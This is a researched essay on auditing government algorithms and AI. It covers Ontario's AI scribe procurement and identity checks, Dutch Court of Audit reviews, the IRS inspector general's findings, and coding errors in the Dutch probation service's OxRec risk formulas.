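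The vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that they could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. Processing it several times would not have broken the promise, and the models behind such tools often give a different answer each time. If a scribe gets the drug wrong in half its attempts, a vendor that runs the recording once has an even chance of a note with the right drug. A vendor that runs it ten times has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of getting at least one such note, which it could submit unedited with a truthful signature. Supply Ontario also requires transcription within 30 seconds, which evaluators cannot verify from a note made elsewhere.

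The errors are better evidence than the clean results, because no vendor had a reason to add a wrong drug to its own note and each could have looked for a better note before submitting. The counts of nine, 12 and 17 are therefore more likely to understate than to overstate how often these scribes failed on the two recordings.

Spence recommended mandatory live demonstrations for future AI purchases. If evaluators play a recording that the vendor has never heard and collect the note as soon as it appears, the vendor cannot choose among several attempts. The vendor still sets up the equipment and may change the model the following month, so a demonstration shows only what the scribe did that day. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but committed only to "consider" live demonstrations.

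### From a vendor's declaration to a government's assurance

The security paperwork had similar weaknesses. Bidders had to provide security documents or a timeline for providing them. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no independent report or certificate, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. Five submitted no threat or privacy assessment, though all 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents. When vendors submitted a report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but did not look for controls on AI risks. They took the vendor's word that patients' data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to provide test results, although a scribe may well misunderstand a patient with an unfamiliar accent.

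Supply Ontario's page for buyers says that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification", which would naturally lead a clinic to conclude that every listed company had supplied one. The agency's February 2026 notice, *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026), offered clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool" that met provincial security and privacy requirements. For 11 of the original 20 vendors, that assurance traced back to the vendor's own declaration in its bid, where there should have been an independent report. Supply Ontario told Spence that all current scribe contracts require a SOC 2 report every year.

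In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, the reporters Giancola and Vescera later looked into two doctors whose praise appeared on the website of ADGScribe, one of the approved scribes. They found that neither doctor was registered to practise anywhere in Canada and that the doctors' photographs appeared elsewhere online under other names. Neither the company nor Supply Ontario answered their questions. Evaluators may never have looked at the testimonials, which were not among the scored criteria. But the purchase relied heavily on vendors' signatures, while the reporters used public registers that no vendor controls.

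The original vendors have not had to compete again. In January 2026, after Spence's staff had finished their fieldwork, Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list to new vendors only. The list has since grown to 29 vendors.

### Testing, doctors' checks and newer models

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government purchasing, rejected Spence's conclusions. According to CJME, he told reporters that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision and that the errors arose only in testing. He also said that doctors who use scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

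He was right that the errors come from tests, but all 20 scribes that made them passed, and clinicians had been able to buy them for a year when he spoke. Spence replied that her own doctor had used one at a recent appointment. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes Crawford describing the stage as one "to see whether we're going to use the scribe or not". If the government relied on the test to decide that, the results seem to count against the tools it approved. A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 physicians use scribes and that there are no known reports of harm to patients. Harm is reported only if somebody notices an error, connects it with the scribe and tells the authorities.

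The argument about doctors' checks is stronger. OntarioMD's guidelines call for doctors to review the notes, and the profession's regulators hold them responsible for their contents. Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, interviewed a geriatrician whose scribe had written that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. He corrected both. But a doctor who has just prescribed a drug will probably spot the name of a different one, and is less likely to notice that a sentence about the patient's low mood is missing. Omissions of that kind were also the most common error in the test.

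Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had read a note, so no one can establish afterwards whether they checked it. Spence recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario will work with vendors to determine whether it is feasible in future purchases. A doctor can click a button without reading the note, so the record would prove only that the doctor had accepted responsibility for it. The Auditor General of Ontario contrasts Ontario with England, where the health service told its hospitals and staff in April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the medical devices regulator.

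Other critics objected that the evidence was old. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the audit covered a 2024 purchase, not current use, and that better systems have since appeared. He is very probably right that the models have improved. Supply Ontario could measure the improvement by playing new recordings to the current versions of all 29 scribes in front of evaluators.

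Falk also warned against pushing clinicians towards unmanaged consumer tools, and one of Spence's examples supports him. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded patients' details at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. An approved list is a sensible response to that danger, as long as approval involves checks that a clinic could not easily make itself.

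The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk if purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. Spence had found that Ontario's purchasing was not disciplined enough, and human review leaves no record. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, written for Healthy Debate by two Toronto family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, argues that headlines about invented information missed the main finding, which was that the agency relied on vendors' claims without independent verification. The article calls for applying that lesson before Supply Ontario buys an electronic medical record system for primary care across the province.

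### An identity check tested on 214 people

Spence, the Auditor General of Ontario, also examined the province's Document Verification Service, which is meant to let people prove who they are online. The service takes a live video of the person, and facial recognition software compares it with their identity document. The ministry relied on two test reports from the vendor, dated November 2022 and February 2023. According to Spence, the vendor itself described the 2022 test group of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The 2023 test, which covered attempts to fool the software with a fake, included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

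The 214 people are too few to reveal much about minorities. A group that makes up five per cent of the population would contribute about 11 people to a representative sample of that size. If the software wrongly rejected one in ten members of that group, there would still be a 31 per cent chance that it accepted all 11 and the test showed no problem.

Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to choose systems that developers have trained and tested on representative data. As the buyer, the ministry was at fault because it had a frank disclosure in its files but did not challenge the reports. At the time of the audit, it had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch. The ministry has since told Spence that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it on diverse users and letting people prove their identity in person.

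### Staff use of AI websites

Microsoft Defender, a security tool on the government network, logs the AI websites that staff visit, so the province had better evidence for the audit of its staff's habits than anyone's word. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 public servants visited about 400 of these websites. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the province had approved, accounted for about six per cent of use. Crawford nevertheless told reporters that "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use", which is inconsistent with the logs for those months. Only 1,800 of the 55,000 public servants had completed the province's voluntary course on responsible use.

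The logs identify the websites, but the ministry had no control that monitored what staff did there, so Spence could report a risk that personal data had leaked but could not tell whether any had. Defender also supplied the safety ratings she used to class 244 of the websites as unsafe or unsecured. Microsoft makes both Defender and the approved alternative to those websites. The ratings may be sound, but ideally an auditor would have checked a sample against another source.

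The ministry told Spence that it had blocked high-risk AI websites since her fieldwork ended, and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. We can't tell how much habits have changed by comparing that figure with the earlier six per cent, because one is a number of people and the other is a share of use. Spence included both of the ministry's claims in her report, noting that her office had not verified them and would revisit them in its follow-up after two years.

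## Audits that asked for records at Dutch agencies and the US tax service

Ontario's evaluators relied mostly on signed statements from companies seeking government contracts. An audit office with a legal right to a public body's files can ask for a record that supports each statement. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this for nine government algorithms in 2022, and the inspector general who oversees the US tax service did it for five AI systems in 2026. Both found that many of the records did not exist.

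### The Dutch framework and the choice of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an audit framework for algorithms in January 2021 because the government had no basic requirements for auditors to apply. The Court says experts inside and outside central government contributed to the framework, which is separate from the AI auditing catalogue it co-wrote with audit offices abroad. In the same project, its auditors looked for proof that one algorithm met the relevant standards. The Court reported that the responsible minister had no information on the algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier.

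In an annex to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the report on the nine algorithms, the Court lists 63 questions and pairs each with a risk:

- Governance and accountability (8 questions), such as whether the organisation has recorded its agreements with contractors.
- Model and data (24), such as whether the data contain a bias against particular groups.
- Privacy (15), such as whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires when the privacy risks are high.
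- IT controls (16), such as whether the organisation keeps logs and who can change the code.

Ethics is a fifth perspective. The Court links most of the 63 questions to an ethical principle, such as fairness, and has no separate questions for ethics.

The auditors chose the nine from algorithms they had listed in 2021 and others from media reports, the national ombudsman and a research institute's inventory. They wanted algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses, and they looked where they thought careless use was most likely. The Court warns against drawing general conclusions about the government from this selection, so the six failures out of nine do not show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

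The requirement of current use also excluded a notorious model that the Benefits department stopped using in July 2020. The model used applicants' nationality in selecting claims for manual checks, which the data protection authority judged discriminatory. The probation service's risk formulas were not among the nine audited either.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
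|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps to judge medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for welfare checks | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores firms' applications for Covid-19 support | Failed | IT controls |
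| Benefits department | Helps to assess rent benefit applications | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps to assess state pension applications | Failed | IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | No control over the supplier, no privacy assessment, IT controls |
| Migration directorate, Ministry of Justice | Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | No recorded controls over the contractor, IT controls |
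| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check, no privacy assessment, surplus data, IT controls |

### What the Court accepted as evidence

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to support the explanation with documents. They also held interviews and considered what they observed during them. At least two people assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main elements.

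Each organisation then saw its assessment and could respond with further documents. In its draft report, the Court stated that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy. The office provided evidence that it had one, and the Court deleted the passage. By contrast, officials in the Robodebt case had used this stage of an investigation to suggest friendlier wording.

The Court also saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked, but it describes no test runs on real or invented cases in its account of the method. This limited what it could say about bias. Most of the organisations had never checked whether their algorithm treated some groups worse than others, so the Court, which did not measure the error rates itself, concluded that it could not rule this out.

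The auditors found gaps in the organisations' knowledge of their own systems. The Enterprise Agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve its model, but it had no recorded analysis of the differences between what firms applied for and what it granted, so nobody could establish whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications. Other organisations took the absence of error messages as proof that their system had processed everyone, although a record can drop out of a batch without triggering an error.

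The National Office for Identity Data had an outside supplier build and run its photo checker. The contract had no clear agreements about the algorithm, and the office did not know which variables the algorithm used. The office could not tell whether the software still did its job, or whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often. The police had collected nationality data they did not need, though they had not used it in their calculations. Their forecasts also drew on historical crime data, which may make more heavily patrolled districts look more criminal than they are.

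### Why access records come first

According to the English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In the slightly different wording of the Dutch report, the six could not tell whether only the staff who needed access had it, or whether only those staff could make changes. The same six organisations failed the audit.

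At the Enterprise Agency, the model approved low-risk applications automatically, and firms received the money within five days. Officials examined the high-risk applications. If an auditor asked a year later why a firm had received €90,000 without a manual check, the agency could produce the rule, its version history and a log entry with the score "low". But if an unknown number of people could change the rule, one of them may have raised a limit, let the application through and restored the limit the next day. If those people could also edit the history and the log, all three records would look normal.

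If an access list shows that four people could change the rule and none of them could edit the log, the auditor can compare the changes in the log with those that managers approved and question the four about any difference. Without the list, the auditor does not know whom to question or which records those people could have altered. Access records therefore matter to every other answer in the framework, including those on bias and privacy.

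Several of the 16 IT questions address ways a list can look sound but be of little use. The Court asks whether administrators share a general account, because a log would then show only that "the administrator" made a change. It also asks whether different people request, approve and carry out changes to access rights. This separation is the main protection against an administrator who quietly adds a name to the access list and later removes it.

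The Court reported no case in which somebody abused this access, and weak controls do not mean that any pension or rent benefit was wrong. The Court had been finding similar weaknesses for years in government IT systems unrelated to algorithms.

### The six organisations' replies

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitisation, asked the ministries to examine whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the faults were being repaired. She left the judgement to the ministries' and organisations' own information and privacy officers. The interior ministry's reply to the Court, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), contains their assessments. These satisfied her that the risks were sufficiently controlled for the time being, and all six algorithms stayed in use.

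Some of the arguments for keeping the algorithms were reasonable. The Enterprise Agency pointed out that firms hit by the pandemic would wait much longer for support without its model. The National Office for Identity Data carried out the missing privacy assessment, tightened its control of the supplier and argued that travellers with unsuitable photographs could have trouble at borders. It added that nobody had complained about the algorithm, but this is weaker evidence because applicants whose photographs are refused may not know that software was involved.

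Other replies disputed the audit. The police objected that the Court had applied general privacy law to a system that falls under the separate act on police data. They also argued that forecasts about neighbourhoods have no legal consequences for individuals, and that a person always checks the result. The legal objection may well be right, but human review is a poor safeguard against skewed crime data if the reviewer relies on the same data. The Court called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying, and asked the responsible minister to make both address the risks.

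The Benefits department runs its rent benefit system in an IT environment with general controls on access, changes and backups. It had shown that those controls work and argued that they also covered the algorithm. The Court had found general controls inadequate because an algorithm needs specific protection against changes to its code and data. The Court's position is stronger, because a general control can show that 300 people are entitled to log in to a platform without showing which of them can change the rule for rent benefit. The Social Insurance Bank objected that the framework was written mainly for self-learning systems and that its own algorithm followed simple rules, but an unauthorised person can change a simple rule just as easily.

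### A survey of 70 organisations

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years. All of them answered, and the Court interviewed 11 in more depth. It states that the findings rest on self-reporting and that it did not check whether the answers were correct or complete.

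The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The organisations could show no risk assessment for 54 per cent of the 433 systems. They reported that they had not made one for 28 per cent, and they did not know whether anyone had made one for the other 26 per cent. They also did not know whether 35 per cent of the systems in use, or about 42, met expectations.

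Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 per cent, appeared in the government's public algorithm register. This percentage is a little unfair, since the 433 include experiments and abandoned projects and not every system has to be registered. But even if all 22 were in use, they would be only 18 per cent of the 120 that were.

The organisations also judged how risky their own systems were. The Court points out that they have an incentive to choose a lower category, which lets them avoid the strict requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Organisations classed 30 of the 433 systems as high-risk, and they had not weighed the risks of a third of those. Given this incentive, and because nobody checked the classifications, the true number of high-risk systems is more likely to be above 30 than below it. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using a kind of AI that the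 act prohibits.

As with the scribes' errors in Ontario, the survey's reports of failure are more credible than its reports of success, since an organisation gains nothing by inventing a failure. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, 58 per cent of the discontinued systems had performed as expected or better, but that assessment presumably came from the people who ran those projects.

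The survey covered far more systems than the 2022 audit but left some kinds out. It used the AI Act's definition, which covers systems that learn from data, so it would not count a decision tree that applies the rules for rent benefit. The Benefits department's algorithm, which failed the 2022 audit, is a decision tree. The survey also excluded military and national security systems and officials' personal use of AI. In 2022 the Court could show that specific controls were missing at specific organisations, but not how common the problem was. An auditor could learn both by drawing a random sample from the 433 systems and demanding the documents for each, although this would miss systems that organisations had failed to report.

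### The register since 2024

The register held 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 at the start of that year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the responsible state secretary to the lower house of parliament. Municipalities and other local bodies also register algorithms, so comparing this total with the Court's count of 433 does not show how complete the register is. The state secretary decided against a legal duty to register for the time being.

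Without such a duty, deadlines have slipped. Government policy required ministries to publish all high-impact algorithms by the end of 2025. The education ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it planned to finish by July 2026, and another ministry gave the end of 2026 as its date (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) reported that the Benefits Intelligence Agency, one of the three that passed in 2022, still had five such algorithms to publish.

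The register also relies on self-reporting, because the organisations write their own entries. The state secretary asked the central government's internal audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries are. This is the most useful step so far, although the service belongs to the same government as the ministries whose entries it checks. He also wants to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into a standard that an independent IT auditor can use to issue an opinion. Since 2023, a directorate of the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has coordinated the supervision of risky algorithms. The authority has urged the new cabinet to invest in the register and in supervisors' capacity.

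The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has continued to audit algorithms. According to a February 2025 letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, it examines three a year, and the organisations know in advance that they will be audited. Advance notice does less harm to an audit of records than to a test, because an organisation would struggle to fabricate two years of consistent access logs, even if it could hastily write a policy. For its 2025 audit, the Court chose algorithms at Customs and, again, the police.

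### Five tax systems and an inspector general

In the United States, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax service. Both are part of the Treasury, but Congress made the inspector general's office independent by statute. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, the office reports to Congress as well as to the Treasury Secretary, and the Secretary generally cannot block an audit. The president can dismiss the inspector general, whereas members of the Dutch Court's board hold office until retirement.

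In a September 2026 report, the inspector general examined five AI systems that help the IRS select its workload, for example by identifying tax returns to examine. The IRS had classed all five as "high-impact", so they must meet the requirements of Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including a documented impact assessment that covers a system's purpose, data quality and possible effects. Agencies must safely stop using any AI function that does not meet these practices.

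Two of the five systems had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had completed assessments for the other three under guidance older than the memo, so none of the five had been assessed under the current rules. Four of the systems had no documents on data testing. The fifth had a detailed file that also covered validation, oversight and the handling of changes, so the IRS was evidently able to keep such records.

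Programme managers and data scientists told the inspector general's staff that they had checked the data and found them fit for use. They may well have done so, but without a record, nobody can establish which data a check covered, when it took place or whether the model has changed since. Managers of the research unit responsible for the data agreed that standard documentation would help the IRS make consistent decisions about risk, but they "did not prioritize" it, according to the report as quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

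The inspector general also found a written statement that seemed to conflict with these assurances. All five systems draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, whose internal web page advises staff not to use its data in place of data from the source systems for operational decisions. Choosing whom to examine is arguably such a decision. The data may still be good enough for this purpose, but the missing tests would have been the way to show that.

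The IRS accepted both recommendations. It said that it had introduced standard procedures for checking data quality on 13 July 2026, and it promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November, seven months after the memo's deadline. Like the six Dutch algorithms, the systems apparently stayed in use meanwhile. In partial defense, managers said that as of July the Treasury had still not given them guidance on carrying out the memo. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that another inspector general also found unmet requirements at the Department of Agriculture.

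The IRS's division of roles remains a weakness. The research unit oversees the data warehouse and also produces the agency's inventory of AI uses. It reports to the chief data and analytics officer, and the acting officer responded to the inspector general. IRS policy also makes that officer responsible for setting up independent reviews of all high-impact uses. For those reviews to be meaningfully independent, the reviewers would need some separation from the research unit.

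According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. The IRS kept 65 of the 126 out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research and development. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reported 61 IRS uses in the list published in January 2026, which matches the number left after those exclusions. The GAO also found that even the IRS's internal inventory left out some of the ways the agency used AI. That inventory had 225 entries by December 2025, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from new systems and how much from better counting.

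### What a complete file would prove

A missing record is itself a finding, and usually a reliable one. An organisation under audit benefits from handing over a favourable document, so if it produces none after repeated requests, the auditor can be fairly confident that none exists. The finding also does not depend on the auditor's technical skill. An audit office can check for the same impact assessment whether a system uses a decision tree or a neural network, and can cover nine organisations in one audit.

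Complete records are only weak evidence that a system makes correct decisions. The Central Judicial Collection Agency passed the Dutch audit partly because it had a written agreement with the vehicle registration authority on service quality and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. These are sensible controls, but the Court did not report how many fines had gone to the wrong address. An agency could answer most of the 63 questions well and still apply a bad rule, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

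An organisation can also produce paperwork to satisfy the auditor. An impact assessment is most useful before an agency decides whether to deploy a system. Officials who write one for a tool that colleagues have relied on for years are under pressure to conclude that it can stay. The National Office for Identity Data reached that conclusion in its assessment after the audit, and the IRS was in the same position as it prepared its own.

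Examination results could serve as evidence of how well the IRS's selection models perform. The IRS had begun to train these models on current tax returns instead of relying on the results of past examinations. In an earlier report, from May 2025, the same inspector general recommended using examination results to monitor and improve the models, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports that a high percentage of the examinations ended with no change to the tax owed.

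Suppose a model selects 1,000 returns and examiners find nothing to correct in 700 of them. Those 700 examinations would have taken up taxpayers' and staff time for nothing, even if the model's file held a current impact assessment, a full set of data tests and an exact access list. Examiners, who did not build the model, produce evidence of how well it selects returns in their ordinary work, but only for the returns selected. The IRS would therefore also need a random sample of the rest, as with the invented council's unflagged claims.

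## The Dutch probation service's risk formulas

The Dutch probation service had better documentation for its main risk tool than the IRS had for most of its AI systems. A scientific journal had published the formula, and the service had commissioned a test on Dutch data before adopting it. But the software it introduced in 2018 did not follow the published formula. Inspectors discovered this only in 2025, when they read the code.

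The service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on suspects and offenders. A probation officer first assesses nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, finances and addiction. The officer then completes OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), which estimates the probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years. Officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software enters the percentage and a category (low, medium or high) in the officer's report. According to the government's Algoritmeregister, the report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge.

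The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, which supervises the Dutch justice system, investigated the probation service between January and October 2025. This was the inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms. Most of the public evidence comes from its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published on 12 February 2026.

### Who built, adapted and validated OxRec

Researchers at the University of Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They derived its weights from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service asked the same developer to validate the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012.

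In that test, OxRec was worse at telling reoffenders from others than it had been in Sweden. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This probability fell from 0.75 to 0.68. OxRec also greatly overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend. The developer corrected this by lowering everybody's result in the same way, without changing the Swedish weights.

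The developer had validated its own model. The service then programmed the formulas into its case system and was responsible for checking its own programming. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to detect a mistake.

### How the answers become a percentage

The developer used Cox regression, a statistical technique that estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with reoffending. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The software then converts the total into a probability. In a Cox model, the conversion typically has this form:

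p = 1 − S^exp(T)

T is the total, and exp(T) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power T. S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period. For general reoffending, OxRec classes a probability below 30 per cent as low, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and above 50 per cent as high.

The service's version has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else. In an example with invented numbers, S is 0.70 for detained people and 0.74 for the rest, and only three answers count: drug misuse adds 0.5, being under 25 adds 0.4 and having a job subtracts 0.2. A 23-year-old prisoner who misuses drugs and had a job has a total of 0.7, and exp(0.7) is about 2.01. The formula for detained people gives 1 − 0.70^2.01, or 51 per cent, which is high. If the two formulas are swapped, the prisoner gets 1 − 0.74^2.01, or 45 per cent, which is medium, and a suspect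 awaiting trial at home with the same three answers gets 51 per cent instead of 45.

A wrong percentage does not always change the category. If the prisoner did not misuse drugs, his total would be 0.2, and the formulas would give 35 and 31 per cent, which are both medium.

### Three faults in the code

The inspectors read the scientific papers, the functional design (the document that specifies what the software should do) and the source code. They also interviewed the service's IT staff. They found three faults and used the version-control system to help establish that all three had been there since 2018.

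1. The two formulas had changed places, which made the estimates too high for people who were not detained and too low for those who were. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) describes the groups as convicted people and suspects, but the dividing line is detention, and many convicted people are never detained.
2. The weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512, although the published figure was 0.571. A difference of 0.059 looks trivial, but in the example above it would lower the prisoner's correct result from 51 to 49 per cent and move him from high to medium.
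3. The software treated people detained for less than six months as not detained.

The first fault, the swap, cancelled out the third. The software sent these people to the formula for the non-detained, which the swap had replaced with the formula for the detained, so they got the right one by accident. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

### What the figure of 21 per cent measures

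To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. They calculated the result for each combination both as the developer intended and as the service had programmed it.

| Share of all combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
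| Probability too low, whatever the category | 75% | 58% |

For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, with extremes above 15.

These are shares of possible answer sheets, not of people. A married woman of 75 with a high income counts as much as an unemployed man of 22, though the service presumably sees far more men like him. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid nevertheless stated in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that the error affected about a quarter of the recommendations. The real share could be higher or lower, depending on how many clients have scores close to 30 or 50 per cent.

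The Dutch version also omits two of the original tool's variables, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis, and the inspectors counted these omissions as part of the deviation. Part of the 21 per cent would therefore remain even if every programming error were fixed. The service dropped migration background because using it would conflict with the constitution's ban on discrimination, so some of the "errors" apparently come from comparing the Dutch version with a formula that the service could not lawfully have used.

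### The Swedish weights

Omitting severe mental illness is harder to defend. The Dutch validation data did not include it, so the software treats every client as not having such an illness, and officers cannot enter one. Its estimate for a client with psychosis is therefore too low. The software gives every client 30.75 per cent of the weight for migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners.

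The service also changed the meaning of 11 of the 13 remaining variables. For example, the Swedish data counted a person as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. Each weight in the model depends on the others, so the usual remedy is to re-estimate them all on Dutch data. The service did not do this in the validation or with the data it collected after 2018.

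Seena Fazel, who led the tool's development, told NL Times (2026) that it was wrong to say OxRec "relies" on older Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Dutch population and published the results. His team adjusted the overall level of predicted risk to Dutch reoffending rates, but the weights that rank one client above another still come from the Swedish data. The inspectorate says it judges only the service's use of the tool, not its scientific quality.

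### Earlier reviews

Several people examined OxRec before 2025 without finding the swap. The developer and his colleagues could not have found it in their validation, because they applied the formulas to historical data before the service's software went into use.

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued that the neighbourhood score in OxRec could stand in for ethnicity. Two authors and Fazel defended the service's use of the tool in a joint reply, and the responsible minister answered questions in parliament. The dispute was about which variables the tool should use, and anyone could read its variables in the published article. The reply said that the neighbourhood score changed the probability by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The inspectors later pointed out that a variable with so little effect probably does not improve the tool enough to justify the risk of discrimination.

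In 2021 researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and a person's criminal record were the two strongest influences on officers' final judgements. The service's data protection assessment of its advisory work contained nothing about algorithms.

The officers were also poorly placed to notice. The software did not show them the weights, and they often never learned whether a client had reoffended. Their final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, but they gave it immediately after seeing the score. They had heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, so an officer who thought 45 per cent was too low for a client had good reason to doubt his own judgement before he doubted the software.

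### The service's response

The inspectorate told the service's directors its first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. When a member of parliament asked why it had not stopped earlier, the state secretary said that the pause affected the daily work of many officers and that the service could not have responsibly paused sooner (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 assessments between July and the pause, some of them with a swap that the directors knew about.

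Officers now advise without the score, and a colleague checks their work. The service wants to bring OxRec back. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) promises a full check of the software first, as well as research into discrimination. The letter mentions "some" adjustments besides the swap but doesn't specify whether they include the rule on short detention. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but by early December it had apparently announced neither the results nor a restart.

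Dutch News reported that Jessica Westerik, director of one of the three organisations, told a television programme she could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely. The inspectorate did not investigate whether they had. It found 97 published court rulings that cite an OxRec estimate. All of them cite the estimate for general reoffending, where the errors were larger.

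The ministry says that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is true of any single case, but the service has data on its clients since 2018. If these include the answers that officers entered, it could recalculate every score, identify the people whose category was wrong, and compare how often officers agreed with wrong and right categories. If they agreed about equally often, they were probably following the tool. People whose category was wrong and who are still in prison or under supervision could also ask for a new assessment.

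### Records that would have exposed the swap

Unlike in the Robodebt case, where officials withheld documents from the Ombudsman, nothing suggests that anyone at the probation service hid the swap. Its staff could honestly have told an auditor that they used a published and validated tool, and the auditor could have confirmed this by reading the article. The article correctly describes a model, but an auditor cannot learn from it which formula a programmer typed into another organisation's system. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms relied mainly on documents and explanations, so it would probably have missed this kind of fault too.

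Four kinds of record could have exposed it:

- **The source code, read against the published formula.** This is how the inspectors found the faults. It requires someone who can read code and a design that states which publication and version the programmer followed.
- **Reference cases with known answers.** The developer could have supplied 50 invented clients and their correct percentages, for the service to run before launch and after every change. In the example above, the test would have expected 51 per cent and got 45. The cases need to cover both groups, every variable and short detentions, because a set without drug users would have missed the wrong weight.
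- **Stored inputs and scores.** An auditor can write the formula again from the article, calculate past scores and compare them with those in the files. The record must hold the raw answers. If it held only the software's own label, "not detained", for someone who had spent four months in prison, the new calculation would repeat the third fault.
- **Forecasts compared with later convictions.** Detained people would have reoffended more often than predicted and others less often. The service did not repeat its validation after 2018, so it never saw this pattern. The comparison would have shown that something was wrong, though not what.

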